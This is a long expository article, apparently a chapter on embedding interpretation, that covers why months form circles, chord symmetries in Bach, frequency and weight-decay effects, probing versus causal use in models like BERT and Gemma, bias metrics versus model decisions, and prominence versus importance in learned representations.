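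The circle doesn't depend on months appearing together. Karkada and colleagues set M to zero for every pair of months, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts, and calculated new embeddings with 1,000 coordinates for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they changed only the statistics for pairs of months and kept all other counts, including those from sentences that contain two months. They also cite a related experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who actually removed every sentence that contained both words of a pair, such as king and queen, and found that the analogies still worked.

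The rest of the vocabulary explains this. "Ski" appears more with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite, so months at similar times of year have similar relations to thousands of other words. The eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the experiment changed at most 144 of 625 million entries. Karkada and colleagues also tried small vocabularies. They recovered a circle from the months plus ten strongly seasonal words, but not from the months plus the number words from "one" to "seventeen".

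The limit of 1,000 coordinates matters because embeddings with enough coordinates to reproduce every entry of M could also reproduce the zeros. Compression tends to preserve patterns that many words share.

Tabular data can contain the same kind of indirect relation. A method trained on co-occurrence will give "nurse" and "teacher" similar embeddings if they appear with the same regions and income bands, even though they never occur in the same record.

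The proofs cover word-embedding methods, while the match with Gemma is empirical. Standard word2vec also has a second table for context words, which again allows embeddings to be rescaled. Karkada and colleagues rule this out by assuming a special starting point for training. These results don't establish whether a language model computes with the circle.

### Chords in Bach

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. A mathematical group is a set of reversible changes that can be applied one after another, such as all the ways to shift the calendar. Storan et al. prove that if every change in a group leaves the co-occurrence statistics the same, the group determines the possible shapes of the embeddings. The text determines only which of these shapes are most prominent and how large they are.

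Their main new test uses 371 Bach chorales containing about 24,000 chords. They studied the 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords of Western music. The group consists of transposition, which moves a chord up or down in pitch, and inversion, which mirrors it and turns major into minor. To measure the symmetry, they averaged all entries of M that the group maps to one another. The averaged matrix had 19 distinct numbers instead of 300, but still accounted for 82% of the variation in M. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to 82%.

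The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords. Once aligned with the embeddings, the predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the actual ones. The circles follow the circle of fifths from music theory, where each step is seven semitones (C, G, D and so on), so C and C sharp are far apart even though they are neighbours in pitch.

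The 0.98 is less independent of the data than it sounds, because the 19 numbers came from the same chorales as the embeddings. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that statistics with the symmetry guarantee the shape, so the empirical discovery is the symmetry itself. They also found the circles in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with an average cosine of 0.91, although the theory doesn't guarantee them in that model.

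Whether a pattern exists can depend on the choice of text. In four stargazing guides totaling 131,000 words, co-occurrence between the names of stars and constellations partly followed their separation in the sky. Embeddings made from the guides matched true sky positions with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled names. A general Wikipedia sample 130 times as long showed no such relation in its co-occurrence statistics, mainly because the same words usually had other meanings there. Storan and colleagues note that many families of words will have no symmetry of this kind. The theory would make no prediction about an ordinary list of occupations unless the words' statistics had such a symmetry.

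### Frequent values, rare values and weight decay

Some of the geometry reflects how often values occur, not what they mean. In *OptEmbed*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained a model on Avazu, a dataset of clicks on mobile ads, and plotted each value's frequency against the length of its embedding (the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates). For three randomly selected features, length grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of frequency. They treat length as a sign of importance and remove the shortest embeddings. This may work well for saving memory, but the plots show only that more common values have longer embeddings.

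The length of an embedding affects its Euclidean distance from other embeddings. In the loan table, the embeddings of teacher and electrician differ only in length, so if electricians were more common in the records, the distance between the two could reflect only that difference in frequency.

One possible reason for the pattern is that common values get more updates. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, studied OLMo 2, a language model whose embedding table is exempt from weight decay. The typical size of an entry grew from 0.020 to 0.153 over the first 300,000 steps, about as much as it would if noisy gradients moved the entries at random. In small networks with weight decay on the table, the size of frequent tokens' embeddings instead settled within 5% of √(η/2λ), which depends only on the learning rate η and the decay strength λ, so it reflected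 the training settings and not the data.

Rare values produce unreliable embeddings, so *Selective Test-Time Compute Scaling for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2026) treats a value's frequency as one sign of how far to trust its embedding. If a value never occurs in training, its embedding stays at its random starting point and its nearest neighbours are accidental, unless weight decay shrinks the embedding towards zero. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) uses this shrinkage to find tokens that a language model has barely seen in training.

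*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that 251 tokens in the language model OLMoE had embeddings of almost zero length, and that none of them occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. The embeddings of 250 of these tokens had lengths between 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths, compared with 0.11 to 0.60 for tokens that did occur in the sample. By Euclidean distance, the 250 tokens are practically identical, although they share only their absence from the sample. By cosine similarity, they should be about as unrelated as their random starting vectors, because weight decay shortens a vector without changing its direction.

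Whether token embeddings end up near zero depends on how the model is built. Liu and colleagues found usable tokens with near-zero embeddings in 67 of 190 models that have separate embedding tables for input and output, but in none of 101 models that use one table for both. With a single table, even the embedding of a token that never appears in training gets a gradient at every step, because the model learns not to predict that token.

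Some training methods deliberately shrink the embeddings of rare values. *OmniTFT* (2025), a forecasting model for intensive-care patients, penalises long embeddings more heavily when the value is rare. Li and Lyu (2025), in *Adaptive Regularization for Large-Scale Sparse Feature Embedding Models*, increase the decay with the number of steps since a value last appeared. They argue that the later layers change at every step, so an embedding that has not been updated for a long time may no longer suit them. Both methods aim to prevent a model from learning noise, and shrinking poorly estimated embeddings is a sensible way to do that. But on a map of the embeddings, it produces a cluster near the origin whose members may share only their rarity.

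Shrinking embeddings doesn't necessarily make the distances between them more accurate. Simchoni and Rosset simulated data with known embeddings and about ten records per value, then compared the learned distances with the true ones. For ordinary embeddings, the normalised error was between 0.34 and 0.48 across eight settings. Penalising squared length slightly increased the error in all eight. Their own method treats each embedding as a random draw from a distribution centred on zero and estimates it from the records. This reduced the error to between 0.23 and 0.33. Some error may be unavoidable, since a network can compute the same function with different distances between embeddings.

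### What closeness is evidence of

An analyst who knows why two values are close can make a true statement about the records, and can often check it without a model:

| Reason for closeness | What it is evidence of | How to check it in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Similar corrections during training | Similar outcomes, either overall or after allowing for other inputs | Compare repayment rates, with and without matching applicants on the other inputs |
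| Presence in the same rows, in a model that sums embeddings | A strong association between two features | Count the rows that contain both values and those that contain only one |
| Training on co-occurrence | Similar relations to other values | Compare how often each value appears with every region and income band |
| Few updates and strong decay | Rarity | Count each value's rows |

Only the first reason necessarily involves the target. As with the Rossmann states, this reason also requires that the model's output responded to the embeddings at some point in training, but that doesn't show that the finished model relies on them. Later layers can stop responding to a direction in the embeddings, and without weight decay the embeddings will stay where the earlier updates left them.

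## Information that is present and information that is used

An embedding table contains a lot of information that later layers may never use. The table normally gives every value its own row, so anyone who has it can match an embedding to its row and identify the value, such as an occupation. This works even before training, because random starting rows are almost never identical. It also works for a feature whose embedding the next layer multiplies by zero.

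Any property of the values is just as easy to read from their embeddings. If every occupation has a different row, a list of the rows for public-sector jobs is enough to recover "public sector" without error. Even a linear probe, which can only draw a flat boundary through the space, can do this when the vectors are long enough. In d dimensions, it can split d + 1 points into any two groups, unless the points lie in a flat space of fewer dimensions. BERT has 768 numbers per token, so a linear probe could fit any yes-or-no label on 769 words, even if the labels were random.

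Researchers guard against memorization by testing probes on words outside the training data, but this is easy to get wrong with tabular data. Suppose an analyst trains a probe on 80% of a lender's applicants and tests it on the other 20%. The test applicants are new, but most of their occupations also appear in the training set, so the probe receives the same vectors and can score close to 100% by memorizing them. For the test to be meaningful, the analyst has to hold out whole occupations, not just individual applicants.

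In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025) measured how much information about the input remains in a tabular transformer's feature embeddings. They trained models on 20,433 records of California house prices with nine input features, eight of them numerical. For each feature, they then fitted a simple decision tree to predict the raw value from the embedding taken before the transformer layers. On test data, the trees recovered at least 96% of the variation in the raw values, averaged over the nine features.

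Thielmann and colleagues asked whether the embeddings preserve each feature well enough to feed a small, readable network for that feature, and the result suggests that they do. But it isn't evidence that the transformer uses all nine features, because the model computes each of these embeddings from one feature alone, and an untrained layer would probably preserve most of the same information.

### Two frozen tables

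Two constructed loan models show how poorly the geometry of a feature's embeddings can indicate how much a model relies on that feature. In both, the occupation embedding table is frozen, so training changes only the later layers.

The first model takes its occupation embeddings from a text model, as Koloski and colleagues did. Nurses are near midwives, and electricians are near plumbers. The model computes

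score = g(w · e(occupation) + v · e(region) + u · e(income band)),

where g converts the sum to a probability and every entry of w is zero. Changing an applicant's occupation never changes the score. Yet every plot, list of neighbours and probe result for the occupation table would be the same if w were large. Nobody has to set w to zero by hand, either. If occupation adds nothing to the prediction once region and income band are known, weight decay will shrink w towards zero while the frozen embeddings stay in their tidy clusters.

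The second model has random occupation embeddings (x, y) and no other inputs. Training has fitted the formula score = 0.2 − 0.2x + 0.8y:

| Occupation | Random embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (1, 1) | 0.8 |
| waiter | (1, 0.5) | 0.4 |
| teacher | (−1, 0.5) | 0.8 |

The map puts nurse 0.5 from waiter and 2.06 from teacher, but the model gives nurses and teachers the same score and waiters half that score. The distances are meaningless, even though the score depends only on occupation. Zhou and colleagues pointed out that strong enough later layers can work with random embeddings.

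Information can therefore be available to a model without appearing in the distances. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, found a similar gap in a different setting. Fifteen measurements of a small transformer helped predict how a training run would respond to a disturbance. Using them to match networks from separate runs improved the matches by 16.1%, but 30% of placebo trials did at least as well. Truong explains that directions unrelated to a property can dominate the distances, even if a decoder can extract the property.

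An embedding table trained with the rest of the network will usually be less extreme than these two cases, because the gradients that update it pass through the layers that use it. Pretrained tables lack this connection to the task.

### A sum that never reaches the output

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a network in which a perfectly readable quantity has no effect. The network adds three digits, i, j and k, and has three hidden units:

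- **Unit 1:** i + j
- **Unit 2:** i + j + k
- **Unit 3:** k

The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only unit 2 affects the output. For the digits 1, 2 and 3, the units have values 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6.

A probe can show that unit 1 encodes i + j perfectly and unit 3 encodes k perfectly, but not that the network adds the first two digits and then adds the third to the result. Geiger and colleagues propose a better test, called an interchange intervention. Unit 1 holds 9 when the network runs on 4, 5 and 6, and the test copies that 9 into unit 1 during the run on 1, 2 and 3. If the network worked that way, the output would become 9 + 3 = 12. The output stays at 6, so the network does not compute the sum this way.

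The network does rely on i and j, since raising either digit by 1 raises the output by 1. That effect goes through unit 2. Changing an input therefore tests whether the model relies on that input, but it can't show that a particular internal copy of the information matters. Similarly, a loan model could rely on occupation through one part of the embedding vector while the clusters the analyst noticed are in another part.

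Trained networks don't have to behave like this one. Geiger and colleagues also studied a BERT-based model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Probes and interventions showed similar trends for nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and full phrases.

### Removing a property from BERT

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019, when researchers catalogued a wide range of information in language models' internal vectors. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses such information by removing a property from the vectors and measuring how much worse BERT became at predicting words.

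To remove a property, they train a linear probe to predict it and then delete the direction that the probe uses. If h is an internal vector and w is that direction, with length 1, the cleaned vector is

h′ = h − (w · h)w.

For example, if h = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 0.8). Every cleaned vector has 0 in the first coordinate, so that coordinate no longer contains any information. Other directions may still encode the property, so Elazar and colleagues train a new probe and repeat the step until the best probe is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

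Deleting directions could do damage whatever they encode. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for BERT's last layer, where word prediction was about 94% accurate before any removal:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
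| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence that a model can leave information unused even when a probe can read it. A probe detected phrase boundaries far better than by guessing, but removing the boundary information slightly improved word prediction. There is also good evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information, because removing it did much more damage than removing random directions. The first row is harder to interpret because removing 738 of 768 directions destroys nearly everything, and the random control was almost as damaging.

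Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with importance (the absolute rank correlation was below 0.1, with a p-value of 0.87). This claim is fragile because there are only six properties, and some are much easier to guess than others. Measuring readability instead as the probe's gain over guessing the most common label gives a rank correlation of 0.77 with the drop in word accuracy, based on the figures in the table. Readability may therefore be a rough guide to importance in this model, except for phrase boundaries.

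The table covers words that BERT could see in the input. Phrase boundaries had some use when Elazar and colleagues hid each word, as in BERT's training. Removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Random removal lowered it by less than half a point. The researchers suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the information could still be readable at the last layer after the model has stopped using it.

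### What a probe reads and what drives an answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a probe's signal affect the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements and instructed it to answer each one incorrectly with "True" or "False". An existing probe can detect whether such statements are true from the model's internal vectors.

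They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where dᵢ is a direction and fᵢ is how active it is. There were 16,384 directions, which they ranked in two ways. The first ranking was purely geometric and used the size of w · dᵢ, where w holds the probe's weights. The second measured how much a small change in fᵢ affected the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False".

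The 100 directions the probe weighs most heavily and the 100 the answer is most sensitive to had only 12 in common, though chance would give 0.6. Tiwari and colleagues then deleted groups of directions and counted how often the answer flipped. Deleting 16 directions near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting directions that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The model kept giving valid answers throughout, so the flips weren't a sign of general breakdown.

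The shared directions had an advantage, since Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their effect on the answer. When they ranked the directions on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap was narrower, at 12.2% against 8.5%. Geometry is more useful when combined with information about activity. Sixteen directions chosen for both alignment and activity flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the sixteen most aligned. A probe can be very sensitive to a direction that is rarely active, and its weights alone don't show how often the direction is active.

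Other models show the same gap to varying degrees. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a language model chose the wrong answer from about fifty candidates. A probe on the final layer found the right answer 73.9% of the time, against a chance rate of about 2%. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, but the causal effect was confined to a small part of the network. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that two Llama models scored relatively well on both readability and causal influence, while Qwen3 14B often had readable concepts with little influence on its predictions.

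### Does a biased geometry predict biased behaviour?

Research on social bias provides a much larger test of whether geometry predicts behaviour. Its standard geometric measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. The test takes two sets of target words, such as career words X and family words Y, and two sets of attribute words, such as male words A and female words B. For each target word t, it computes

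s(t) = average cosine of t with A − average cosine of t with B.

A positive s means that the word is closer to the male words. The effect size is then

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all target words.

Suppose two career words have s = 0.3 and 0.1, and two family words have s = −0.1 and −0.3. The averages are 0.2 and −0.2, the standard deviation is 0.22, and d is 1.79. If all four values were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.79. The effect size d can therefore be large even when the differences in cosine are tiny, because it measures the separation between the two sets relative to the spread among the words.

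Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT predicts bias in systems that use word embeddings. They made many versions of word2vec and fastText embeddings with more or less bias, either by removing stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. They froze each version, trained a network on top of it, and compared the network's precision or recall for different groups.

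Some of the networks did coreference, working out who a pronoun refers to, such as whether "she" is the physician or the secretary. Others detected hate speech in English or Spanish. Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation between bias in the embeddings and bias in the application held in every setting. For coreference, there was a moderate positive correlation when the models used word2vec but none when they used fastText. For English hate speech, the correlation with the gap in recall was positive when the researchers had moved the word vectors and negative when they had edited the text. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommend measuring bias in the application itself.

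Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two measures often concerned different biases. A standard WEAT list might compare mathematics with the arts, while the coreference test was about occupations. They repeated the English experiments with 45 versions of the embeddings, taking their WEAT words from the application tests. The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the gap in performance:

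| Application | Standard WEAT words | Words from the application test |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, by gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, by gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, by race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

Matching the words raised the correlation from almost none to strong for coreference, but made little difference for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suspect that the tasks differ in how directly they depend on the vectors. Linking "she" to an occupation depends on the two words that WEAT compares, whereas a tweet containing a hateful word isn't necessarily hate speech.

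The correlations are strong partly because, in the matched condition, Katô and Miyao altered the embeddings using expanded versions of the word lists they used for WEAT. The results are good evidence that deliberately changing the distances WEAT measures changes how a network trained on the embeddings behaves, but weaker evidence that WEAT can predict differences between ordinary embeddings. Even at a WEAT score of 0, there was a gap of about 0.1 in F1 on the coreference test, so a neutral score didn't guarantee neutral behaviour.

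### Associations and decisions in current models

The dispute has continued with language models. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues that some earlier null results may come from measuring bias differently in the pretrained model and in the task. Using the same measures for both, it found that biases in pretrained models can carry over to tasks set by prompts.

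WEAT is still in use. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports WEAT effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45 for job postings to support its findings on biased hiring decisions. The paper treats these scores as indirect evidence because they come from two embedding models, while separate chat models made the decisions.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared associations and decisions in the same eight models, using Chilean surnames. It measured associations from the models' answers rather than their embeddings. Each model divided 100 points among outcomes, such as more and less prestigious universities, for a person with a given surname. Each model also scored profiles that differed only in surname for hiring, academic selection, research fellowships and legal aid.

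Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, but its decisions for the two groups were equivalent within a tenth of a standard deviation. Five of the eight models met that standard. Across models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20 (p = 0.63), but this is weak evidence because there were only eight models and almost no variation in the decisions. Gemini's result is better evidence that a model can have a strong association without it changing the model's decisions.

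Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, ran the experiment closest to the loan example. They gave the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically White or typically Black name. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It approved only the White-named applicant in 12 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 10. Changing the name therefore changed the decision in about 1.5% of pairs, but these changes nearly cancelled out in the overall approval rates.

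The names still clearly affected the model's internal vectors. Tripathy and Buckmann computed the average difference between the two groups' vectors at each layer. Its length grew from almost 0 to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. They then added multiples of this difference to the vectors of 32 approved White-named applicants. In the middle layers, adding 40 times the difference turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Shifting the vectors of Black-named applicants in the opposite direction had little effect. Differences between names from the same racial group were smaller and had much less effect.

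The experiment shows that later layers can respond to this direction when it is strong enough, but not that they respond at its natural size, where the matched pairs suggest the net effect is close to zero. Tripathy and Buckmann also took the difference from late layers and added it in a middle layer, where 10 times the difference flipped every approval. They conclude that the late layers amplify a signal relevant to decisions. But the late-layer difference is also much longer, so multiplying it by the same number adds a larger vector, which may explain part of its greater effect.

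A model may use the information it represents about some attributes but not others. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), stating a user's race or gender shifted a model's internal estimate of the user's expertise but largely left its answers unchanged. Socioeconomic status affected both the estimate and the answers. Race did matter in the admissions and hiring decisions studied in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), which used interventions to find where models represent an applicant's race. Altering that representation reduced the bias.

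### A stand-in for ethnicity

Suppose the lender's analyst finds that regions on the loan model's map cluster by ethnic make-up, although the model has no input for ethnicity. The model has access to a stand-in for ethnicity, and the analyst may worry that it uses it. The same map is compatible with two very different models:

| Region | Embedding | Score, model A | Score, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
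| North | (0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Coast | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| South | (3, 0) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| East | (3, 1) | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The first coordinate follows ethnic make-up and the second follows local unemployment. On the map, North is next to Coast, and South is next to East. Model A subtracts 0.2 times the second coordinate from 0.8, so its scores depend only on the unemployment coordinate. Model B subtracts 0.1 times the first coordinate, so its scores depend only on the ethnic make-up coordinate. Both models rely on region, but only model B's scores follow the clusters on the map. A third model could have the same embeddings and ignore region completely.

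A model can use region as a proxy for ethnicity even if the region embeddings are random, because the labels alone distinguish areas with different ethnic make-up. An analyst who finds no ethnic clusters in the embeddings therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't use this proxy.

Model A can still produce unequal results. Suppose 70% of applicants from one ethnic group live in Coast or East, compared with 30% of other applicants. The group's average score is 0.66, and everyone else's is 0.74. If the lender knows the applicants' ethnicity, it can find this gap by comparing the scores directly. The gap may be a serious problem for the lender, but it isn't evidence that the model uses the ethnic pattern in its embeddings.

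## Whether prominent structure shows what matters and how the model computes

Even when a model uses the information in its embeddings, the most prominent pattern on a map of them may not be the one that matters most. Clusters and principal components show where the vectors vary most, but a model can depend just as heavily on a direction in which they vary little.

A small example has two hidden units and two yes-or-no properties:

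| Property 1 | Property 2 | Hidden vector |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | (−3, −1) |
| no | yes | (−3, 1) |
| yes | no | (3, −1) |
| yes | yes | (3, 1) |

The network has two outputs, both always correct. One indicates whether the first coordinate is positive (property 1) and the other whether the second is (property 2), so the two properties are equally important. But a map would show two clusters that differ only in property 1, because the points are 2 apart within a cluster and at least 6 apart between clusters.

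### An easy feature and a hard one

Ordinary training can produce this imbalance, as Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found. They trained small networks on lists of 32 binary inputs (an appendix gives 64) to report two properties, which they call features:

- **Easy:** A
- **Hard:** (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

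Each letter stands for a different input, and the remaining inputs are noise. The hard feature is 1 when an odd number of its four inputs are 1, so changing any one of them changes the feature's value. Each feature had its own output, and the networks learned to compute both perfectly on new data.

Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. Let h be a hidden vector, with the average over all inputs subtracted, and let ĥ be the best linear prediction of h from the feature's value alone. The share of variance explained is

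R² = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h‖²).

In the small example, every hidden vector has a squared length of 10. Property 1 alone predicts (3, 0) or (−3, 0), which leaves a squared error of 1, so its R² is 0.9. The R² for property 2 is 0.1.

In a follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) reported that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the trained networks and the hard one about 5%. Much of the remaining variance had no effect on the answers. The layer had 64 units but fed only two outputs, so its activity could vary along 62 of its 64 dimensions without changing those outputs.

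A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with both values of the hard feature mixed together in each. The hard feature appeared only in the third component. It appeared one component later for each extra easy feature that a network had to learn, so with four easy features it appeared in the sixth. t-SNE showed the hard feature more clearly than PCA when there was one easy feature, but with four, the hard feature was difficult to see in t-SNE too.

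The network used the hard feature even though it was less prominent. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the predicted hidden vectors for the two values of a feature and added multiples of it to the hidden vectors. This could flip every answer about that feature without changing any answer about the other one. Flipping the answers about the hard feature took a smaller change to the vectors, as in the small example, where the two values of property 2 are only 2 apart.

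### Why the easy feature stands out

The easy feature explained more variance than the hard one partly because the networks learned it first. They learned it almost immediately, but the variance it explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while they were learning the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance. Training on the easy feature first changed little, since networks learn it first anyway.

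Hard features can also take more forms inside a network. To detect that exactly one of X and Y is 1, a network can compute "X or Y, but not both" or "X without Y, or Y without X". The intermediate steps differ, and a regression on the final answer misses some of them. Lampinen and colleagues therefore gave each of the 16 possible patterns of W, X, Y and Z its own one-hot code and measured how much variance all the codes explained together. With this measure, the gap vanished and sometimes reversed slightly in networks that had learned the hard feature first, but it stayed large in networks that had learned both features together.

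In another experiment, networks learned two easy and two hard features, and one of each kind was present in only 10% of the data instead of 50%. The rarer features explained less variance, even though the networks' outputs were always correct for all four.

Some networks reversed the bias toward easy features, so analysts cannot correct for it by assuming that the most prominent feature is always the easiest. ResNet image classifiers represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although they learned colour first. The simple networks ended up slightly favouring the hard feature when trained with the Adam algorithm and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

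### Similar geometry, different computations

The same bias affects comparisons between models. Representational similarity analysis measures the distances between each network's representations of every pair of inputs, then correlates the two networks' lists of distances. In the follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues used it to compare a network that computed both an easy and a hard feature with networks that computed only one of them. The network that computed both looked very similar to those that computed only the easy feature and very different from those that computed only the hard one.

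Some networks trained on the same hard tasks even looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs. Using cosine instead of Euclidean distance gave much the same results. Braun and colleagues had constructed such mismatches in linear networks by choosing the weights, but here ordinary training produced them.

*Representation biases* also describes an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A scheme that van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 shows how this can work. In a toy version, the secret key is 101. To decrypt a number, divide it by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd (which means 1) or even (which means 0):

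| Encrypted number | Remainder | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 714 | 7 | 1 |
| 717 | 10 | 0 |
| 219 | 17 | 1 |
| 714 + 717 = 1,431 | 17 | 1 |
| 714 × 717 = 511,938 | 70 | 0 |

Adding the encrypted numbers gives an encrypted answer to whether exactly one of the original values is 1, and multiplying them gives an encrypted answer to whether both are. These two operations are enough to build any calculation on yes-or-no values, although real schemes need much larger numbers and must keep the remainders from growing too large. The distance between two encrypted numbers doesn't show whether they encrypt the same value. For example, 714 and 717 are only 3 apart but encrypt opposite values, while 714 and 219 encrypt the same one.

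Homomorphic encryption proves that a system can compute reliably without a readable geometry, but it isn't evidence that trained networks work this way. Lampinen and colleagues note that it is too slow for many uses, and suggest that similar practical limits may lead networks to use simpler formats.

They still think analysing representations is useful. The easy feature that stood out in their plots did control one of the outputs, and the networks that looked similar did share part of their computation. But the bias could leave an account of the model incomplete. They warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the signals that are easiest to detect and overlook others that matter. Interventions only partly help, because researchers usually use the same plots and regressions to choose what to intervene on.

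### From hidden layers to embedding tables

These experiments concern hidden layers, where each point represents a whole input rather than one value of a categorical feature, so only some of the results apply to embedding tables.

The argument about variance applies to learned feature embeddings. Suppose occupation embeddings vary by ±3 along a direction for sector and by ±1 along a direction for seniority, and the next layer gives these directions weights of 0.05 and 0.15. Each direction then changes the score by ±0.15, but a map of the embeddings would mostly show differences in sector. The results are also directly relevant to TabTransformer's contextual embeddings, because these are hidden vectors.

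The contrast between easy and hard features carries over less well to embedding tables. A table has a separate row for every value, so it can store any property of a single value equally easily. The regression on 16 one-hot codes depended on the same fact. If those 16 patterns were values of one categorical feature, the "hard" property would be no harder to learn than any other split into two equal groups. An effect is harder to learn when it depends on a combination of features, for example if seniority matters only in some regions. A network would probably learn such an effect later, which could make it less prominent in the table, but neither paper tested this.

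How closely prominence tracks importance also depends on the number of outputs. Lampinen and colleagues gave each feature its own output, whereas a loan model has a single score. With a single linear output, weight decay brings embedding distances closer to differences in score, and so brings prominence closer to importance. The Rossmann shop embeddings are an encouraging example, since their most prominent direction closely followed sales. There is less reason to trust prominence in a model that has many outputs or uses a frozen embedding table from elsewhere.

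When someone reuses the vectors, a new model can also come to rely on a feature because it is prominent in them. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on their networks' hidden vectors to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. Similarly, if a lender feeds an existing occupation table into a new model, the model could favour whichever property is most prominent in the table.

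### Numbers on a circle

Even if the most visible pattern is important to a model, the map may not show how the model uses it. Researchers have studied this problem most closely with modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 3 hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. Each number had its own row in an embedding table, and the networks received no information about the numbers' order or size. They reached perfect accuracy on sums left out of training, which rules out simple memorisation.

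In many of these networks, the embeddings formed several circles, each in its own pair of dimensions. The months form a circle in language models because of patterns in text, but here the circles came from training on sums. On one circle, the number a has the coordinates

E(a) = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 360° × k / 59,

and k is a whole number that differs between circles. On a circle with k = 17, the neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52, because 7 × 17 = 119, which is one step more than two full turns. Two numbers can therefore be neighbours on one circle and far apart on another.

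### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues describe two ways to add numbers using the same circle. For a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour takes up 30°. The "Clock" procedure adds 10 and 3 as follows:

1. Look up the two points, at 300° and 90°.
2. Add the angles by multiplying coordinates: cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)), and similarly for the sine. The result is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°.
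3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The highest score goes to 1, which is at 30°.

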